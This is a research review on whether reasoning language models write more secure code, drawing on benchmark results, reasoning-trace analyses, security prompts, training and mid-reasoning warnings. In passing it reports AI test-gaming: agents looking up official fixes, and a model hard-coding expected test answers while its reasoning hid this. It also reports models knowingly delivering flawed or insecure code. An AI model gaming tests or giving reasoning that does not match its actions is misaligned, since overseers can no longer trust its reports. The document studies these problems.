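Taking more steps did not help either. Claude Fable 5 had the highest joint rate and took the fewest steps per task, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many. For most models, secure solutions took about as many steps as insecure ones. Steps include reading files and running tests, so the step count is only a rough measure of how much a model reasoned.

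The kind of flaw mattered more. The six models together produced working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts when the flaw concerned memory safety, where the defence is often a check on the length of some data. The rate was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address it should refuse, and 0.7% for exposing private information. To prevent those last two, a model must decide which addresses are forbidden or which data are private, and the task description never includes that information. Log injection in Veracode's tasks presents a similar difficulty.

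Even at maximum effort, the models also did not use all of their ability. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for a secure implementation, GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and its functional rate fell by only 1.5 points.

In the last of the three surveys, *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues ran four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on the CWEval tasks. They generated ten programs per task and counted a task as solved if at least one program passed. This overstates how often a user would get a passing program from one try.

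| Newest version tested | At least one working and secure program | Gap to at least one working program (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.5% | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 17.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | about 64% | 25.2 |

Using a statistical model, Cannavale and colleagues estimate that the gap narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude between the first and fourth versions in each line. They describe the narrowing as only marginal, at about five points, but that figure covers only the change from the first version to the second. Llama's gap did not change significantly.

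Some flaws did not become rarer. Every working program for the log-injection tasks was vulnerable, whichever model wrote it. For reads beyond the end of a block of memory, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote no vulnerable programs, whereas all the working programs by GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were vulnerable. The researchers attribute this to the newer models writing more elaborate code. But CWEval has so few tasks for each type of flaw that the reversal could come from one task.

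The researchers ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning effort set to "none" to make it comparable with its predecessors. Its improvement, the largest in the study, therefore happened without built-in reasoning. This shows that changes in training alone can make code considerably more secure, and Veracode's comparison of reasoning models with mostly older ones can't separate the effect of such changes from the effect of reasoning.

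### What else differs between models

The surveys by Kabanov and by Wu and colleagues show a large gap between working code and secure code in models that reason. They can't show that reasoning caused the gap, because neither has a matching group without reasoning. For example, the published joint rate for Claude Fable 5 would be 25% whether maximum effort had raised it from 15% or lowered it from 35%.

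Comparing reasoning models with other models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in other ways. Of the 450 tasks in Wu and colleagues' results, 198 were secured by at least one of the six models, but only 19 by all six. Security experts examined 20 failures per model and found that the causes differed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's published code from memory, including the flaw. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left out basic defences, and Qwen3.8-Max often wrote code that froze or ran too slowly. Anthropic's safety filter also blocked some of Fable's attempts. Memorized code, coding tendencies and filters all affect the score, but a table that labels models only as "reasoning" or "other" doesn't show them.

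Results also depend on the coding tool a model runs in. In Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* (2026), another security company's ranking based on the SusVibes tasks, Gemini 3 Pro solved 31.8% of the tasks in Cursor and 41.9% in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor wrote working code on 84.4% of tasks and secure code on 7.8%, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex managed 62.6% and 17.3%. These last two results look like a tradeoff, but they differ in developer, training and tool, and Gemini 3 Pro in Cursor did badly on both measures. Some agents had also looked up the official fixes in the projects' histories, so Endor Labs added a check for this.

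On BaxBench, reasoning models and other models wrote similarly insecure code when the prompt didn't mention security. When researchers turned on reasoning in the same model, security usually changed by a few points, sometimes for the worse. In Veracode's July ranking, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11 points higher than its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.7. Differences of that size between versions of a model could easily hide an effect of reasoning or be mistaken for one.

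## What reasoning traces show about security

Security tests show whether a program is vulnerable, but not whether the model considered the attack when writing it. Researchers can look for evidence of this in the model's full reasoning trace if the developer makes it visible. If the trace never mentions the attack, the model may not have learned about the attack or may have had no reason to apply what it learned. If the trace describes the attack but the code is still vulnerable, the error arose in turning that reasoning into code.

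### What models write about before they code

Most of a coding trace is about making the program work. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (Halim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,150 traces from five open models on 230 Python tasks drawn from real projects. Two annotators labelled the model's actions in each trace and identified 15 kinds, grouped into gathering requirements, planning a solution, writing code and reflecting on it. None of the 15 is about security. The closest are identifying constraints, edge cases and flaws, and the edge cases in the paper's example are an empty list and a missing dictionary key. Those inputs can crash a program by accident, unlike inputs an attacker chooses to make it misbehave.

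One task is to write a function that runs given commands with given arguments, the kind of code where command injection occurs. Halim and colleagues quote a passage in which a Qwen3 model's reasoning covers whether the parameter `commands` holds one command or several, but not who supplies them.

Huang and colleagues labelled 104 traces from four models in a similar way, assigning one main purpose to each of 3,943 segments. In code generation, 43.0% of segments were about choosing an implementation, 34.3% about checking it and 17.1% about understanding the task. Their labels also include no category for security.

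The missing category doesn't prove that the models ignored attacks. Huang and colleagues took their code-generation tasks from short exercises, which seldom contain anything an attacker could exploit. The annotators could also have filed a remark about hostile input under constraints, edge cases or checking. The two studies show what the traces are mostly about, but not how often models consider an attack when one is possible.

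Reasoning traces also show that a model's review of its own code can fail even when the model is checking only whether the code works. Halim and colleagues describe Qwen3-14B testing a function that converts file sizes to bytes. The model calculated that 1.5 gigabytes is 1,990,659,072 bytes instead of 1,610,612,736, and marked the test as passed. Qwen3-1.7B wrote that its code might have issues, called it "the best I can do under time constraints", and delivered it anyway.

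### A flaw the model had already described

In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) give an example of the same failure in security. They asked the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for a function that builds a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. If the domain is `example.com` and the prefix is `shop`, the result should point to `shop.example.com`.

This is dangerous because the user's text comes first. In a web address, the server name ends at the first slash, question mark or hash sign. If the user supplies `evil.com#` as the prefix, the address becomes `evil.com#.example.com`, and a program that fetches it contacts `evil.com`, even though the address still contains the trusted domain. This flaw is called server-side request forgery, and it is one of those that leading models most often failed to prevent in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

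The trace shows how the flaw got into the code:

1. While considering "empty or invalid" prefixes, the model named `#` and `?` as characters that make a prefix invalid.
2. It drafted the function with a check that rejected empty prefixes and prefixes containing a slash, but not ones containing `#` or `?`.
3. It reviewed the draft, noted that it covered the empty case, and concluded that the check was sufficient.
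4. It delivered the draft unchanged.

The code blocks only one of the three characters that end the server's name, although the model had listed the other two earlier. Its review didn't catch the omission because it covered only the cases the draft handled and didn't return to that list. The code would pass a functional test that used ordinary prefixes.

### Does mentioning security go with safer code?

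To measure how common such failures are, Han and colleagues gave six open models 173 tasks in five programming languages. They took 97 tasks from CWEval and 76 from SecCodeBench, another benchmark that runs both functional and security tests. Depending on the model, 13.2% to 35.6% of working outputs failed a security test on CWEval, as did 42.6% to 61.3% on SecCodeBench. Of the 1,038 outputs, 888 worked, and 324 of those were insecure.

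The researchers then searched the traces for words containing "secur" or "vulnerab". Among working outputs whose trace contained such a word, 5.4% to 61.1% were still insecure, depending on the model and benchmark. Han and colleagues conclude that mentioning security doesn't reliably prevent insecure code.

That is true, but it doesn't show whether code is safer when the trace mentions security. Answering that requires comparing those outputs with the ones whose traces don't mention it. The counts below combine all six models and are calculated from the published percentages.

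| Insecure share of working outputs | Trace contains a security word | Trace contains none |
|---|---|---|
| CWEval | 36 of 194 (18.6%) | 95 of 334 (28.4%) |
| SecCodeBench | 72 of 159 (45.3%) | 121 of 201 (60.2%) |

On both benchmarks, code was less often insecure when the trace contained a security word. Differences between the models explain only part of this. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the traces of secure outputs contained such a word at least as often as those of insecure outputs. The exception was Qwen3.6 on CWEval.

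Even so, the reasoning may not cause the difference. Some tasks, such as encrypting a message, are obviously about security, which could lead a model both to use the word in its reasoning and to write a well-known safe solution. Han and colleagues treat these figures only as correlations.

The word search is also crude. It misses traces that discuss SQL injection or malicious input without using either word stem, and it would miss a trace like the one in the example if the model listed `#` and `?` simply as invalid characters. It also counts a passing remark that the code "should be secure" as much as a careful analysis. *SecPI* (2026) has a language model grade each trace from 0 to 5 for its attention to the relevant flaws. This avoids relying on particular words, but the scores depend on the grader's judgement.

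### When the flaw appears

Reasoning models often write out most of their program before they finish reasoning. Han and colleagues compared each final program with the blocks of code in its reasoning trace. They measured the share of the program's lines, excluding comments and blank lines, that appear word for word in some block. They also measured how far through the trace the closest-matching block ends and how many tokens of reasoning follow it.

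In the table, the first three columns of results give CWEval and then SecCodeBench. The last two combine both benchmarks.

| Model | Delivered lines already in the trace (%) | Point in the trace where the draft ends (%) | Reasoning tokens after the draft | Insecure working outputs | Vulnerable drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 98.6, 99.8 | 45.2, 51.3 | 1,472, 1,811 | 67 | 5 |
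| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 88.5, 95.2 | 81.2, 67.7 | 627, 708 | 68 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.9, 73.5 | 76.2, 76.5 | 6,028, 5,147 | 51 | 25 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 78.5, 85.3 | 77.5, 83.1 | 343, 325 | 56 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 79.5, 86.8 | 87.5, 89.1 | 217, 253 | 38 | 5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4, 68.8 | 82.0, 84.3 | 229, 203 | 44 | 4 |

Between 52.4% and 99.8% of the lines in the final code were already in the reasoning trace. This measure can overstate how finished a draft was, because common lines such as closing brackets count even if they come from a draft the model abandoned. It can also understate how finished the draft was, because code written outside a marked block doesn't count.

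Han and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the flaws by running automated security rules over the traces as well as the final answers. The rules flagged a problem in the trace for 299 of the 324 insecure outputs, and only in the final answer for another 24. The rules had been fitted to code written for these same tasks, so the high detection rate wouldn't carry over to new tasks. Still, the results show that the vulnerable code was usually in the trace well before the model delivered it.

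Models sometimes fixed vulnerable drafts without help. The rules also flagged 70 traces that led to secure programs. The researchers read those traces and found that 25 were false alarms, but in the other 45 the draft was vulnerable and the model repaired it later in its reasoning. Adding these to the 299 gives about 344 traces with a vulnerable draft, of which the models fixed roughly one in eight.

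These repairs are the clearest sign in the traces that reasoning can make code safer. More than half came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also wrote by far the most reasoning after its drafts. But extra reasoning after the draft isn't enough by itself. Qwen3.6 wrote the second most, yet it fixed only five drafts and delivered 67 insecure programs. In the subdomain example, it approved a flaw while reasoning after its draft.

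### When the prompt states the requirement

Rawal and colleagues publish a trace in which the model did apply a security requirement from its reasoning to its code. In a conversation about editing code, the user first asked for a message-signing function that always used SHA-256, a secure algorithm. In the third message, the user asked for a function that accepts the name of any algorithm on a list and raises an error for unsupported or insecure ones.

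Without thinking, Qwen3-8B wrote code that checked only whether an algorithm was supported. The code's list of supported algorithms included insecure ones, so a caller could sign messages with them. With thinking, the model copied out 18 permitted algorithms and planned a check against that list. Then it wrote, "But also, the user says to raise ValueError for insecure algorithms." It named MD5, SHA-1 and RIPEMD-160 as insecure and planned a second check to reject them. The resulting program passed all the tests.

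Rawal and colleagues speculate that planning helps a model reconcile several requirements. This is a single chosen example, and the two runs probably also differed in temperature, as they did elsewhere in the study. The trace does show that the second check came from reviewing the user's message, which stated the requirement. In the subdomain example, by contrast, the model had to keep track of a danger raised only in its own reasoning.

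In another example from Rawal and colleagues, a reasoning model lost a less explicit requirement. The task was to log chat messages and reject any that exceeded "established limits", without saying what the limits were. When OpenAI's o3 received the whole task in one message, it limited both the number of messages and their size. When the task arrived in three messages, it limited only the number, so an attacker could exhaust the program's memory by sending enormous messages.

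### Reasoning about a defence without writing it

Asking for a security review makes a model more likely to discuss the danger, but the model can still write code with the flaw. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 strict security requirements and told them to re-read their drafts and fix any weaknesses. They used only tasks on which the model had written insecure code at least once. With these instructions, 187 runs still produced working but insecure code, and the researchers read every trace.

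In 72% of those runs, the model had identified the potential vulnerability. Sometimes it chose not to fix the vulnerability, reasoning that the user hadn't asked for the defence or that another part of the system would provide it. In other cases it wrote an incomplete defence. One program blocked requests to private network addresses but still followed redirects automatically, so an attacker could supply a public address that redirected to a private one. In the remaining 28%, the model reviewed unrelated risks and missed the flaw.

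The 72% shows that a model can recognise a flaw in its code and still fail to fix it. It doesn't mean that models usually recognise such flaws, because it covers only the failures that remained after the prompt asked for a review.

In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in much smaller models. They took 166 sections from eleven public requirements documents, including those for a password manager and a police case-management system. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters planned the functions each section needed. For each function, the model had to write three to six steps of reasoning and then the C++ code. One prompt began "Write C++ code", and the other asked for secure, robust and defensive code.

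The security prompt raised the share of reasoning steps about validation, memory, threats or prevention from 7.1% to 18.1%. Little of the increase came from repeating the prompt's phrases. The increase was about the same whether or not the requirement concerned security, and the steps referred to specific pieces of code less often. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that the models may simply add cautious language when told to be careful.

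The share of functions with some content that contained a check the researchers' pattern search could find also rose, from 22.9% to 39.2%. But when the reasoning mentioned a check, the search found none in 50.1% of functions under the security prompt and 66.5% under the general prompt. In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B described how it would parse a website's HTML and scan it for harmful content, and named libraries it would use. The function it wrote contained only comments and `return true`, so it approved every page.

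Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the prompt changed the reasoning broadly but the code only in part. Their figures support the claim that the code changed only in part better than the claim that the reasoning changed more. The rise in the reasoning, from 7.1% to 18.1%, counts steps, while the rise in the code, from 22.9% to 39.2%, counts functions. If both are counted by function, the share whose reasoning mentions a check rose from 48.7% to 67.9%, a smaller proportional increase than in the code. The prompt clearly did not change whether the code was complete. More than a quarter of the functions were empty or placeholders under either prompt, and few of the assembled files compiled.

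The size of the gap is uncertain. The pattern search accepts any recognised check, even if it isn't the one the reasoning described, which makes the gap look smaller. It can also miss a check written in an unusual way, which makes the gap look larger. People verified the study's labels for reasoning steps and placeholder functions, but not this comparison.

The reasoning also differs from a reasoning model's trace. The prompt required the models to write a short explanation in a field before the code. One of the four models, DeepCoder, also writes a long trace, but Mahmud and colleagues didn't analyse it. Their results are better evidence about small models asked to explain themselves than about models trained to reason at length.

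### Whether the trace explains the code

All these traces come from open models or models that wrote their reasoning as part of the answer. Han and colleagues left out GPT and Gemini because their developers return only summaries of the reasoning. A summary could omit a draft that the model later repaired or a brief remark about an attack, so the same measurements on summaries would be unreliable. It is therefore unknown whether the strongest closed models lose track of dangers in the same way.

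Even a complete trace may not show what determined the answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool. They could often predict the decision from the model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards the other choice, the decision changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) likewise reports that a model's final answer can be predicted from its internal activity before the reasoning begins.

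The problem also occurs in programming. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a small model trained to pass visible tests often stored the expected answers in a lookup table instead of solving the task. Its reasoning contained only generic debugging and didn't mention the table. A model could likewise leave out a security defence for a reason that doesn't appear in its trace. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers who use traces as evidence should first test whether they reflect how the model reached its answer.

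Traces are better evidence of when a model wrote a vulnerability than of why. If a vulnerable line appears in a draft in the trace and again in the delivered program, the model wrote it before it finished reasoning. A model's stated reason for omitting a defence, such as that another part of the system will provide it, is much weaker evidence of why the model left it out. The text of a trace does seem to affect whether code works, since Qwen3-32B solved fewer HumanEval Pro tasks when Huang and colleagues kept only the first quarter of its traces.

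The larger gap in the evidence is that these studies rarely run the same model both with and without reasoning. Han and colleagues ran all six models with reasoning on, and Mahmud and colleagues required reasoning under both prompts. Halim and colleagues ran three Qwen3 models both ways and found that reasoning changed the share of working programs by −3.5 to +2.2 percentage points, but they didn't test security. Rawal and colleagues tested security both ways but analysed the traces for only a few chosen examples.

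Without that comparison, even the 45 repaired drafts don't establish that reasoning made the code safer. A model answering directly might have delivered the same vulnerable code, in which case reasoning helped, or it might have written the safe version at once. Running the six models on the 173 tasks with reasoning turned off, where possible, would show how often each happens.

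## Attempts to make the reasoning cover security

Researchers have tried to direct a model's reasoning towards security by adding a sentence to the prompt, training the model further or inserting warnings into the reasoning trace. These attempts also test the tradeoff, because if the same model then writes safer code, that is evidence that it already had the ability and wasn't using it. The evidence is stronger when researchers make only a general request for secure code, which adds no knowledge, than when they list flaws or defences that the model would otherwise have to identify itself.

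### Three prompts for the same web applications

Vero and colleagues built BaxBench from 28 applications, such as a calculator, a forum and a shopping cart. A model must write the server side of each in 14 different web frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. It receives a formal specification of the requests and replies but no hint about security. Security experts wrote the attacks used to test the finished applications. Most target the application from outside, as a visitor could. Others examine the data it left on disk, for example by trying common passwords against the stored ones.

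The calculator receives text such as "1 + 2*3" and returns the result. The quickest solution in Python is `eval`, which runs any text as a program, so an attacker can send a command instead of a sum. Qwen2.5 72B used `eval` when the prompt didn't mention security, but wrote code that accepts only arithmetic when given security instructions.

Vero and colleagues compared three prompts. The first has no security reminder. The second adds a general reminder to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities. The third also names and describes the flaws that the attacks look for. Vero and colleagues call the third prompt unrealistic because a programmer would have to foresee every flaw.

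Without a reminder, the three reasoning models had joint rates of 37% (o3-mini), 35% (DeepSeek-R1) and 31% (o1), and the eight other models ranged from 5% to 34%. Vero and colleagues found that the general reminder considerably improved all three reasoning models but made no significant difference to the others they examined. They conclude that reasoning helps a model anticipate vulnerabilities.

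The best support for that conclusion is a comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not reason before answering. Without a reminder, both models wrote working code on 56% of tasks, and their joint rates were 35% and 34%. The general reminder raised Sonnet's joint rate by only two points. General coding ability therefore can't easily explain why R1 gained more, although the two models also differ in developer and training.

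Vero and colleagues show the reasoning models' results with reminders only in a chart, but the benchmark's leaderboard now includes Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reproduces that model's scores. Each cell in the table gives the results with no reminder, with the general reminder and with the reminder that names the flaws. The last column is calculated from the other two.

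| Model | Joint rate (%) | Functional rate (%) | Conditional security rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking on | 56.1 → 66.1 → 68.6 | 86.2 → 84.7 → 80.9 | 65 → 78 → 85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34 → 36 → 38 | 56 → 48 → 43 | 61 → 75 → 88 |
| GPT-4o | 22 → 23 → 30 | 45 → 42 → 38 | 49 → 55 → 79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 → 21 → 28 | 40 → 39 → 39 | 48 → 54 → 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 → 9 → 12 | 22 → 20 → 18 | 41 → 45 → 67 |

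The general reminder alone gave Opus 4.5 80% of the benefit of the full list, but gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 less than a quarter of it. Opus 4.5 could therefore work out most of the list for itself. One would expect this difference if reasoning helps a model work out which attacks apply to a task.

Sonnet's results suggest a second advantage. The general reminder made working code safer by about the same amount for Sonnet and Opus 4.5, but it lowered Sonnet's correctness by eight points and Opus 4.5's by 1.5. Sonnet identified the dangers but often failed to write a working program that avoided them. Vero and colleagues likewise found that security instructions reduced correctness much less in reasoning models. Some of the benefit they attribute to anticipating vulnerabilities may therefore come from handling the extra requirements without breaking the program. Opus 4.5 is also a much newer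 model, and the table lacks its scores with thinking off, so it is unclear how much of either advantage comes from reasoning.

Models sometimes fail to prevent log injection even though they can. They rarely prevented it in Veracode's tests, and without a security reminder, every working version of a BaxBench application that records messages in a log was open to it. With reminders, models wrote mostly secure versions of that application.

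Vero and colleagues also ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an agent on 351 of the tasks. Like a reasoning trace, an agent's extra work gives the model more computation before it delivers a program, although the two differ. Each table cell compares a direct answer with the agent's.

| Prompt | Functional rate (%) | Joint rate (%) | Conditional security rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.6 → 59.5 | 32.9 → 31.8 | 61 → 53 |
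| General reminder | 45.5 → 47.7 | 34.5 → 35.1 | 76 → 74 |
| Reminder naming the flaws | 41.0 → 45.9 | 35.4 → 39.0 | 86 → 85 |

Without a security reminder, the extra effort increased the number of working programs but not the number of secure ones, so the share of programs that worked but were insecure rose from 20.7% to 27.7%. When the prompt named the flaws, most of the additional working programs were also secure, so there was almost no tradeoff.

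### What the lost correctness consists of

Security instructions can lower correctness even on problems that pose no security risk. *SecPI* added a general security reminder to the programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench, and o4-mini's score fell by 4.1 points, from 73.1% to 69.0%. The paper's text gives o3's loss as 6.2 points, but its table shows a drop from 59.4% to 52.3%, or 7.1 points. Among four open reasoning models, the effect ranged from a loss of 5.8 points to a gain of 1.2. Each model had one attempt per problem, so some of this variation is probably chance.

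On tasks that do involve security, some failures occur because the code is stricter than the tests expect. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, published in October 2026, tries to distinguish these failures from those caused by broken programs. Its author maintains a catalogue of security requirements and a tool that selects the ones relevant to a task. In the main BaxBench experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on wrote each of the 28 applications once per prompt, in a single framework.

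| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Conditional security rate | Security tests incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 26 | 17 | 65% | 5 |
| Selected requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% | 10 |
| Reminder naming the flaws | 27 | 23 | 85% | 7 |

Working code was about as secure with the selected requirements as with the list of tested flaws, although the tool had no access to the tests. But the number of applications that were both working and secure rose by only one, because six applications that had worked without the requirements now failed. Two of the six had real errors. One rejected every valid arithmetic expression, and the other used a library that was not installed.

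The other four applications were stricter than the tests. Besides the one that rejected "pass1" as too short a password, one would not start when given the benchmark's 11-character secret key, one rejected a request containing a field that was not in the specification, and one rejected a request that did not declare its content type. If the tests had accepted these four and no attack had succeeded, the requirements would have produced 22 working and secure applications. Strict code can also keep security tests from finishing. If a login service rejects the test's login request, the test ends before the attack begins, which partly explains why twice as many applications had incomplete security tests.

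The author then changed the test values in a separate experiment, in which a coding agent wrote the applications. With longer passwords, longer keys and valid card numbers, the requirements went from one application behind the ordinary prompt to three ahead in one framework, and from two behind to equal in another. But the author chose the new values after seeing the results.

Functional failures on a second benchmark, DualGauge, had a similar mixture of causes. On 59 short Python tasks, the requirements raised the share that passed every security test from 44.1% to 78.0%, while the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. Of the 23 tasks that became secure, 17 failed at least one functional test. The author attributes seven of these failures to stricter code, four to details that the task had left open, four to the testing software and only two to mistakes by the model.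 DualGauge uses a language model to judge security, and in two cases the judge marked every security test as passed for a program that had not run.

These experiments are too small to measure the loss of correctness precisely. With 28 applications, the study had about a 14% chance of detecting a 12.5-point change in the joint rate, which is the published benefit of naming the flaws for Opus 4.5. The one person who classified the failures had also designed the tool. The examples do show that some of the apparent loss comes from the tests. Ong and Vikati (2026) test coding agents on a web application and require it to reject the password "a", even though their prompt sets no minimum length. An application that requires passwords of at least eight characters would pass their test but fail BaxBench's.

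### Training a model to list possible flaws

A reminder works only if somebody writes it. SecPI trains reasoning models to think about security without one. The training has three steps:

1. The researchers took a tenth of a large collection of ordinary Python exercises and asked a language model which flaws a solution to each might contain. They kept the 1,327 exercises for which it named at least one.
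2. They had DeepSeek-R1 solve these exercises with a prompt that told it to list the CWE types that might apply, draft working code, and then check and revise the draft against the list. They saved its reasoning and its programs.
3. They trained other models to produce this reasoning and code from the exercise alone, with the security prompt removed. The model therefore learns to look for flaws when nobody has asked it to.

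Training a model with 32 billion parameters this way cost less than $100.

One example is a function that produces a welcome message for a website. Without a defence, a visitor could exploit it for cross-site scripting by registering program code as a user name. QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, wrote a correct greeting, but its reasoning never mentioned the attack. When it was told to write secure code, its reasoning covered security in general, and its code removed the spaces around the name, which does not prevent the attack. After SecPI training, its reasoning went through the possible types of flaw and identified cross-site scripting, and its code escaped the name so that a browser would display it as text.

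The table shows QwQ 32B's results on CWEval. The functional rates are calculated from the first two columns. The last two columns, based on keyword searches of the reasoning traces, show how many traces mention security at all and what share of each task's relevant flaws the trace mentions.

| | Joint rate (%) | Conditional security rate (%) | Functional rate (%) | Traces that mention security (%) | Relevant flaws mentioned (%) |
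|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 48.2 | 57.5 | 84 | 45.5 | 14.5 |
| General reminder | 54.1 | 66.1 | 82 | 67.7 | 21.7 |
| Prompt asking for a list of flaws | 60.7 | 77.6 | 78 | 99.8 | 39.5 |
| After training, no reminder | 62.2 | 87.5 | 71 | 100.0 | 51.8 |

The prompt in the third row tells the model to list flaws and check its code, without specifying which flaws to look for. It raised QwQ's joint rate by 12.5 points, compared with 14 from training. QwQ could therefore already find and prevent many of these flaws, but it didn't do so by default.

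Almost every trace in the last two rows mentions security, yet the trained model's working code was ten points more secure. The trained model also mentioned the relevant flaws more often, which fits the welcome-message example, where thinking about security in general led to a useless defence. QwQ's traces also scored higher after training when a language model graded them, with the average rising from 59.1 to 78.8 out of 100.

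Training also appears to have reduced correctness more than *SecPI* suggests. The paper describes functional correctness as preserved, based on reported LiveCodeBench changes ranging from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of about 2, though its table shows a loss of 7.0 points for one Qwen model. But on CWEval, if the conditional rates come from pooled counts, QwQ's functional rate fell by about 13 points and those of the other three trained models fell by 5 to 11. The joint rates of those three still rose by 7 to 8 points, because many more of their working programs were secure. Nobody sorted the failures by cause, so some programs may have failed because they were stricter than the tests.

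The researchers also argue that training preserves general coding ability better than a reminder does, citing the losses of o3 and o4-mini. But QwQ lost 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench after training, compared with 1.8 with the general reminder and none with the prompt asking for a list of flaws.

Since DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training examples, the trained models might have learned new facts about security from it. To test this, the researchers trained QwQ on its own traces. Its conditional security rate still rose from 57.5% to 74.9%, and its joint rate rose from 48.2% to 56.8%, so these gains came from the model's own knowledge. A Qwen model trained on its own traces gained 15.2 points in conditional security but only 0.7 in the joint rate, so it too wrote more secure code but fewer working programs.

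Results from different training exercises suggest that the models mainly learned a habit of looking for flaws. QwQ's joint rate rose by 7.6 points after training on practical exercises that DeepSeek-R1 had solved with the security prompt, even though the filter had found no possible flaw in them. Training on contest problems, which offer little to analyse, lowered the rate by 2.3 points. Training on traces from a prompt that named the flaws also helped less, although that prompt worked best when given to a model without this training. The researchers explain that DeepSeek-R1 treated the named flaws as requirements and skipped the search that the trained model needed to learn.

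If training teaches a habit of searching for flaws, it should also help with types of flaw missing from the training examples. The researchers trained QwQ only on injection flaws and tested it on memory-safety flaws, and then did the reverse. Security improved in both cases, but the published figures for the size of the improvement are inconsistent. The table gives joint rates higher than the conditional rates, which is impossible, so its row labels are probably swapped. If they are, training on injection flaws raised the joint rate on memory-safety flaws by 26.0 points, but the abstract gives 9.9. Training only on Python also raised the four models' joint rates in other languages by 4.5 to 14.0 points.

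The gains were smaller on BaxBench, where QwQ's joint rate rose from 18.4% to 22.0%. Both versions of the model had extra training on the task format. Looking for flaws cannot help much when a model struggles to build a working application at all.

### A warning in the middle of the reasoning

Models often write a vulnerable draft well before they finish reasoning. SecReason, a system built by Han and colleagues, points out the flaw during that interval. It looks for blocks of code in the trace as the model writes. When the model completes a statement, SecReason checks it against rules for flaws visible in a single line, such as a call to an outdated encryption function. Other flaws involve several lines, such as when one line reads a visitor's text and another puts it into a system command. SecReason checks for those when the model finishes a function or a block of code, and again at the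 end.

When a rule matches, SecReason stops the model and adds a short warning to the trace. The warning contains the type of flaw, the offending code, a suggested fix and a request to keep the program working. The model then continues from that point with its earlier reasoning intact. SecReason interrupts at most three times for the same rule.

Han and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4, which they could run on their own server. They again used only tasks on which the unaided model had written insecure code at least once, so the unaided rates in the table are low. The table gives joint rates in percent.

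| | Qwen3.6, CWEval | Qwen3.6, SecCodeBench | Gemma 4, CWEval | Gemma 4, SecCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 14.4 | 10.8 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| Strict security prompt | 66.2 | 57.4 | 63.9 | 55.5 |
| Prompt describing the task's flaw and its defences | 87.7 | 64.6 | 91.0 | 67.7 |
| Warning after the program is finished | 84.6 | 67.2 | 96.1 | 77.3 |
| SecReason's warning during reasoning | 88.2 | 72.8 | 98.1 | 81.4 |

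The second row, for the prompt that told the models to re-read and fix their drafts, may be the most informative about ability the models have but don't normally use. Without being told anything about the flaw, both models went from failing most of these tasks to writing working, secure code more than half the time. The tasks were chosen because the models had failed them, which slightly exaggerates the gain, since some would have gone better on a second try anyway. But without help the models had written insecure code in 79% to 92% of the runs, so luck explains little of the gain.

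SecReason's results depend on scanner rules that Han and colleagues fitted to the test tasks. They had a language model write the rules from the two models' unaided answers to those tasks, and the rules caught 99.7% of the insecure programs. When they wrote rules from half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, the rules caught 7.0%. The rates of 72.8% to 98.1% therefore show how well a warning can work when the scanner almost always finds the flaw, which no existing scanner does on new code.

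Han and colleagues also ran SecReason with a public set of rules that they had not fitted to these tasks. The joint rate over both benchmarks rose from 12.6% unaided to 27.7% for Qwen3.6, and from 6.9% to 23.2% for Gemma 4. Most of the insecure programs never triggered a warning under the public rules. With the fitted rules, the joint rates were 80.5% and 88.3%. The strict security prompt reached about 62% and 59% when the benchmarks are combined in the same way, so a developer who had only the public rules would have done much better with the prompt.

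When SecReason's warning omitted the suggested fix but still gave the type of flaw and the offending line, the joint rate fell from 80.5% to 60.3% for Qwen3.6 and from 88.3% to 62.4% for Gemma 4. These rates are close to those with the strict prompt, which identifies no flaw. The other 20 to 26 points depended on telling the models how to fix the flaw, rather than on what they already knew.

The timing of the warning mattered less for security. Giving the same warning after the program was finished produced joint rates at most six points lower, and the difference was significant only for Qwen3.6. But the model then had to write its whole response again, which took 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens.

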